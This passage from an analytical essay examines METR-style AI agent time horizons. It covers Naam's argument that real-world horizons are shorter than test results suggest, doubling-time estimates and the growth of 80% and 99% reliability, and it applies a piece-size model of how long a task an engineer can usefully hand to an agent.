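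### Naam's argument that real horizons are far shorter

The technology writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's data to challenge forecasts based on METR's chart. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, which had published a similar chart for a single period. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faults in the agents' tools. He finds that test-based estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The gap is more than a hundredfold for the original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very fast progress that its creators have since revised.

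Naam's factor of 33 compares real data with a projection. It implies an 80% horizon of nearly nine hours (33 times 16 minutes), which nobody has measured. The projection comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, and a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five more points on the index. The longest 80% horizon that Naam reports from METR's tests is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times the OpenAI figure of 16 minutes. Models have improved since then, so 15 is probably too low for the agents of October, but 33 depends on the rule of thumb still holding for models too strong for METR to test well.

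The two sides may also measure time differently. METR's human times are for a capable programmer who is new to the project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's September report defines task length only as the estimated time a human would take. If that human is a researcher who knows the code, one of OpenAI's two-hour tasks could correspond to a METR task of up to 20 hours. Naam argues that a factor of ten is too small to explain the gap, but it would explain most of the 15-fold gap with METR's measured figure.

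Naam's figure may still be more useful to an engineer who plans to hand over her own work. She knows her database, so she will estimate a task by her own speed, not a newcomer's. If she is ten times as fast as the people METR timed, an agent with a 16-hour horizon on METR's scale has a horizon of about an hour and a half when measured by her speed.

The November figures allow a rough test of Naam's estimate. The next table uses METR's logistic curve, drawn through the success rates of the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the groups' time ranges.

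| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon from the fitted curve | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon from the fitted curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October estimate at 80% matches Naam's, though this must be partly luck because his figure includes an upward adjustment. The gap between tests and use also appears without extrapolation. On a logistic curve with a β of 0.8, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete about 80% of tasks at 2.8 hours and 70% at 5.7 hours. OpenAI's agents completed 46% and 35% of tasks in the ranges around those lengths.

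Naam also claims that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on tests predict. The table is also consistent with this. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is only a little slower than most estimates from tests. But the 80% horizon grew by less than a third.

That second growth rate is sensitive to small changes in the data, because both success rates in each month are below 50% and the 80% horizon lies far outside the range of the data. If agents had completed 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper, the 80% horizon would be 36 minutes, and it would have grown about as fast as the 50% horizon. A change of a few points in the mix of tasks could easily have that effect. Naam's monthly data cover tasks of several lengths, which makes them better evidence than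 two groups of long tasks, but the same changes in delegation affect them.

Earlier in November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had taken a contrary view in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), arguing that progress is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. He relied on METR's conclusion, from a study of Anthropic's internal data, that the company was improving its models' capabilities about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

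METR's study used an index of well-defined tasks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that these tasks are easy to verify and that the index may exaggerate the real improvement. Models could therefore get better at such tasks twice as fast as before while researchers still had to redo much of the messier work. METR had better access to Anthropic than any outsider has had to OpenAI's task data, but Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

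### Research without a known answer

None of these figures shows how agents do on problems that people have not already solved. METR tried to measure this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 recorded steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared what agents and people have to spend to speed up the training. The budget at which both get the same improvement is the agent's *expenditure horizon*. The agent is better value than a person only below that budget.

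METR interviewed two of the most active volunteers and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for every 1% of extra speed, or roughly $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. Most of that time had gone into ideas that failed. METR considers the figure very uncertain.

Six models then started from the 78th record, set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and the model itself. METR found that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 sped up the training by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. At $2,500 per 1%, volunteers would have achieved about 4% with $10,000. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, and the highest corresponds to 22 hours of a person's work.

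Twenty-two hours is surprisingly long next to the horizons at OpenAI, but the two measures are not equivalent. An agent that finds a small improvement cheaply can have a long expenditure horizon without being able to do 22 hours of research reliably. The agents started from a program that many people had already improved, so the easy gains were gone. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, although many were not very original. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since then, so the result may already be out of date.

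The speedrun still has a clear score, because anyone can time the training. In November 2026, METR also compared agents with people on tasks that require more judgement, such as designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. Someone has to decide whether an evaluation is well designed, so the results depend on the judge's standard, as they do when a maintainer accepts or rejects a patch.

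### How long people let agents run

Success rates do not measure how much work people leave to an agent before they check it. In Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, which cover single runs, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

OpenAI's newer figures give total running time instead of the length of each run. In October, agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays, or nearly 46 hours, per researcher per calendar day, up from about half a workday in May. This is possible only because agents run in parallel. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16. The same total could come from long or short runs, since four agents would reach 46 hours by running for more than 11 hours each, and 16 agents by running for less than three.

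eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* warned about the same confusion in September, when OpenAI gave a figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. That number adds up the time of all agents, including those that other agents start, and does not mean that one agent did three days of research on its own.

The total does limit how closely researchers can supervise their agents. A researcher who spent eight hours a day only supervising agents could give about ten minutes of attention to each hour the agents run. Researchers also have other work, so a lot of their agents' work must go without a close look or wait for one.

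At this scale the running cost is no longer negligible. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day in October, up from $1,500 in September, and at the 90th percentile they cost $23,000. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed in the speedrun, $2,400 would pay for 16 hours of skilled work. The developers that He and colleagues studied each used about $856 worth of Claude Code in a month. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price to run its own models. But a company working the same way would have to include these costs in *a*, the cost that grows with the length of a piece, so the best length for a piece would be shorter.

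OpenAI's staff nevertheless value the agents highly. OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep the most advanced coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. In another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Respondents did not have to give anything up, so their answers are weak evidence of how much the agents are worth. But they fit the break-even rule, under which even an agent that often fails can save time.

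## How fast the feasible piece is growing

The best agents have improved since METR estimated a 16-hour horizon in May 2026, so an engineer who chose a piece length then should recalculate it. How much longer her pieces can be depends first on the *doubling time*, the time it takes for the best agents' time horizon to double.

### Doubling times

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but it has grown faster lately. By Lee's figures, the longest horizon rose from four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, a doubling about every six months. It then rose to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a doubling about every three and a half months.

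The latest estimates are close to that second rate. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling about every four months. METR updated its chart in November, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the new doubling time as roughly 3.6 months.

| Estimate | Data | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
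|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | Models from 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| METR, January 2026 | Models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, January 2026 | Models since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| METR, January 2026 | Models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| UK AI Security Institute (80% horizon) | METR's results up to May 2026 | about 4 months | 8 times |
| METR, November 2026, as given by Faisal | METR's updated chart | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

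The estimates differ mostly because they start at different dates. Later starting points give shorter doubling times, which is consistent with growth having sped up around 2024. The newest estimate, about 110 days, is longer than METR's 89 days from January, so it isn't evidence that growth has sped up again since then.

The choice of test tasks also has a large effect on the measured growth rate. When METR enlarged its suite in January, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose and its estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell. The growth between these two models is a doubling every 5.2 months on the old suite and every 3.6 months on the new one. METR's trend uses many more models, but in January METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. ErnestScribbler's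 finding that doubling times change by less than 10% applies only to errors in the human times, not to a change of tasks.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first eight months of 2025. METR's later figure for the whole period since 2024 is shorter than either. Some of the difference comes from the models of late 2025 and some from the new tasks, but nobody has published a breakdown.

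METR fits an exponential trend because it matched the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. That comparison predates most of the recent acceleration, so it is weak evidence against faster-than-exponential growth. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown. An S-shaped curve fitted only to its early part can level off almost anywhere, depending on small differences in the data.

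The trend is probably a better guide to how fast the feasible length will grow for an engineer's own kind of task than to how long a task she can hand over today. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a field whose horizon is a hundredth of another's is about two years behind it.

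### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR needed longer tasks to keep measuring the trend because those behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues introduced a suite that includes tasks METR estimates would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. Models still did worse where the work called for judgement, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

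The result that drew the most attention is that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This is a round, second-hand figure that Faisal takes from a report in The Information. If it refers to the 50% horizon, as METR's headline numbers usually do, the model has about a 50% chance of finishing a task that takes a person about 40 hours.

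Other evidence makes 40 hours plausible. GPT-5's horizon on METR's January suite was 214 minutes, and Astra came out 13 months later, so a 40-hour horizon for Astra implies a doubling about every 3.7 months, almost exactly the reported trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam mentions an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the strongest available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd used Anthropic's internal index of model capability, so his estimate doesn't depend on Astra's results, but it assumes that index scores can be converted into task lengths.

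The 40-hour estimate also falls within METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours. The two models could therefore differ very little on this measure, even though METR's central estimates of 16 and 40 hours suggest more than a doubling. Lee quotes METR's David Rein on the earlier estimate for Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

Longer tasks let METR measure longer horizons, but it is harder to estimate accurately how long those tasks take people. A fourfold error in an agent's horizon equals two doublings, or about seven months of growth. Random errors would mostly cancel out, but if METR's researchers tend to overestimate how long month-long projects take, the chart will show growth speeding up as agents reach those tasks, even if their actual progress has not sped up.

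A longer horizon also doesn't make an agent good value. According to The Decoder, METR found in earlier tests that agents are often faster than people on simple, cheap tasks but fall behind as budgets grow and tasks get harder. An agent that can finish a week of work might therefore still cost more than the person it replaces.

### Does reliability keep up?

An engineer who needs an agent to be right most of the time cares more about its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, than its 50% horizon. If the agent's success curve shifts right on a logarithmic scale of task length without changing shape, both horizons grow by the same factor. If the curve also flattens as it shifts, the 50% horizon grows faster than the 80% horizon.

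In 2025 the curve seemed to be flattening. In *tdko's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts, tdo (2025) noted that GPT-5 had raised the best 50% horizon from 1 hour 50 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes, but the best 80% horizon only from 20 minutes to 25. Claude Opus 4.5 then more than doubled GPT-5's 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* described as about the same as older models.

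| Model | Added to METR's page | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 10 |
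| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | about 4 hours | at least 4 |

Between April and December 2025, the 50% horizon in the table grew almost fivefold and the 80% horizon less than twofold. In the next five months, the 80% horizon grew about ninefold. Over the whole 13 months, both grew about sixteenfold, doubling every 3.3 months on average. Either period alone would have given a misleading picture of how fast reliability was improving.

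Part of this swing is probably an artefact. The first four rows come from METR's first suite, whose curves METR fitted with the penalty that made them too flat. On the enlarged suite, Zhao estimates the steepness β for Opus 4.5 at about 0.8, whereas the horizons in the table imply about 0.6. The four-hour figure for Mythos Preview is Naam's. The model had passed most of the long tasks METR could give it, so its 50% horizon may be much longer than 16 hours, which would make its curve flatter than the ratio of 4 suggests.

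METR considers the two trends very similar and expects the true horizons at higher success rates to follow them. Marcus objects that without data at 95% or 99%, nobody knows whether those curves will keep rising. METR's expectation is reasonable for 90% or so, because the 80% horizon has kept pace over the longer run. At 99% it is a guess, because rare slips on easy tasks matter more there than anything METR's suite can test.

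### From half the time to 99%

Suppose METR is right and every horizon grows at the same rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours can't yet do 40-hour tasks 99% of the time, but a later agent will, once the 99% horizon has doubled enough times to reach 40 hours. If the hazard rate is constant, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon, so this takes log₂ 69, or 6.1, doublings. On a logistic curve it takes log₂(99)/β doublings, which is 8.3 if β is 0.8. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is about 22 months with a constant hazard rate and 30 months on the logistic curve.

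| Required success rate | Constant hazard rate | Logistic, β = 0.8 | Logistic, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 doublings, 6 months | 2.5 doublings, 9 months | 3.3 doublings, 12 months |
| 95% | 3.8 doublings, 14 months | 5.3 doublings, 19 months | 7.1 doublings, 25 months |
| 99% | 6.1 doublings, 22 months | 8.3 doublings, 30 months | 11 doublings, 40 months |

If the best agents of November 2026 can succeed half the time on tasks that take a working week, then on these assumptions an agent will reach a 99% success rate on such tasks between September 2028 and the spring of 2030.

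METR's published horizons allow a rough test of the first row. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes in April 2025. The first model in the earlier table with an 80% horizon that long is Opus 4.6, released more than ten months later. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of that length nine months later. Both lags are closest to the β = 0.8 column. They are probably a little too long, since METR can record a longer horizon only after a company releases a new model.

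The 99% row can't be tested this way, and it could be wrong for several reasons. The simplest is that the doubling time could change. If it went back to seven months, the 22 and 30 months would become 43 and 58. At METR's 89 days, they would become 18 and 24.

The steepness of the curve matters just as much. If β rose from 0.6 to 1 while the 50% horizon stayed the same, the 99% horizon would become 21 times longer, equal to almost 16 months of growth. Developers could do this by training agents to stop making mistakes on easy tasks, and the change would barely show on a chart of 50% horizons. If they concentrated on the hardest tasks instead, the curve would flatten and the lag would grow.

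Errors that don't depend on length, such as misread briefs, would break the calculation altogether, because no number of doublings removes them.

An engineer may not need the agent to succeed 99% of the time, which is far more than METR got from the professionals it timed. She can also reach 99% sooner by checking the agent's work. If her check catches nine in ten wrong results and the agent succeeds 90% of the time, 98.9% of the results she accepts will be right. The 90% horizon reaches a given length about 10 months after the 50% horizon with a constant hazard rate, and about 14 months after it with a β of 0.8. A good check therefore saves a year or more of waiting for better agents.

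### What growth does for the best piece

If someone checks every piece and sends wrong ones back, the best length for a piece grows in proportion to the horizon when the fixed overhead of briefing and checking dominates, and with the square root of the horizon when lost work and reviewing dominate. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, so the best length would grow tenfold in the first case and about threefold in the second.

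The next table applies the full formula from the piece-size model, assuming a constant hazard rate and a fixed overhead of half an hour per piece. As before, *a* is the overhead that grows with the piece, in hours per hour of human time.

| 50% horizon | Best piece, *a* = 0 | Best piece, *a* = 0.1 | Best piece, *a* = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (Mythos Preview) | 23 hours | 8.5 hours | 5.7 hours |
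| 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra) | 58 hours | 15 hours | 9.5 hours |
| 400 hours (a year later, at the same pace) | 580 hours | 51 hours | 32 hours |

With *a* at 0.1, the best piece length for an agent that succeeds half the time on ten-week tasks would be little more than one week. The savings grow even more slowly than the pieces. At the best length, an hour of progress takes about 14 minutes of the engineer's time with a 16-hour horizon, ten minutes with a 40-hour horizon and seven minutes with a 400-hour horizon. It cannot take less than six minutes, because *a* alone accounts for that much. Once the horizon is 40 hours, halving *a* would save her more time than a tenfold increase in the horizon.

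These horizons come from test tasks, and horizons for real work are much shorter. The 50% horizon fitted to OpenAI's figures for October was 2.2 hours, which gives a best piece of about 2.2 hours when *a* is 0.1. If that horizon kept doubling every five months, as it did between March and October, it would reach almost 12 hours after a year, and the best piece would be seven hours. A researcher's best interval for checking an agent would then have grown from a couple of hours to about a working day.

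### Faster, slower or the same

The argument for faster growth is that AI is speeding up AI research. METR's study of Anthropic estimated the speedup there at about 1.9 times, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz. METR attributed most of the speedup to help from AI models. If AI is speeding up its own development, each new model should help shorten the next doubling.

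If growth in the length of tasks that agents can do had sped up by the same factor, the doubling time would have dropped from about three and a half months to under two. METR's November trend shows no drop close to that size. But Kinniment and colleagues tested public models, and the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when its unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz concedes that, looking only at public models, one could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

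How much of the speedup comes from AI is also in dispute. Naam cites economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Outsiders can't settle the question without the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

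A slowdown is also plausible. Much of the growth since 2024 seems to have come from reinforcement learning, which developers could expand quickly because it started as a small part of their computing budget. Once it is a large part, another tenfold increase would require a much larger total budget, and the doubling time might return towards seven months. Some forecasters expected this to begin in 2026, but METR's figure of 3.6 months shows no sign of it so far. Reinforcement learning also works best where a program can check the answer, so horizons on tasks that need judgement may grow more slowly even if METR's trend continues.

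The table projects each case to November 2027, starting from a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The 80% and 99% horizons assume a logistic curve with β = 0.8, and the best piece uses the constant hazard rate formula with *a* = 0.1.

| Case | Doubling time | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Best piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 7 months | 130 hours | 23 hours | 25 minutes | 28 hours |
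| Same pace | 3.6 months | 400 hours | 71 hours | 1.3 hours | 51 hours |
| Faster | 1.8 months | 4,100 hours | 720 hours | 13 hours | 170 hours |

The 50% horizon in the fastest case is about 30 times that in the slowest, but the best piece to hand over is only six times as long. An engineer planning next year's work therefore needs only a rough estimate of the doubling time if she reviews the results. If she plans to leave the work unchecked, she needs a more precise one, because the 99% horizon ranges from less than half an hour to more than a working day.

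Past forecasts of the horizon have missed in both directions. In August 2025, Greenblatt looked back at arguments that had led him to take very fast progress seriously. Those arguments implied that the 50% horizon might already have reached eight hours, but it was then a little over two hours. METR's estimate for the best model passed eight hours about six months later, with Opus 4.6.

The original *AI 2027* scenario fared similarly at first. A commenter on tdo's post read its fastest curve as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, and called GPT-5's 25 minutes strong evidence against it. The commenter saw no way for a model eight times better to appear that year, and none did. But by Naam's figure, Mythos Preview had a four-hour 80% horizon by the following spring, so the curve was only months early. Real agents have fallen further behind the scenario since then. According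 to Naam, agents in the scenario could by now do tasks that take people months. Two months of work is about three doublings beyond a working week, which would take 11 months at the present pace, or longer if the scenario's figure is for 80% success.

In 2026 some forecasts turned out too low. A METR staff member published predictions for the year on 14 January, and about a month later wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that the software forecasts already felt "much too conservative". The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, shortened its timelines again after METR's report on Anthropic, and its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, now expects an explosive acceleration in 2027. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks some people are overreacting to that report. He puts the chance of an AI system that can fully automate AI research by the end of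 2027 at a little under 50%.
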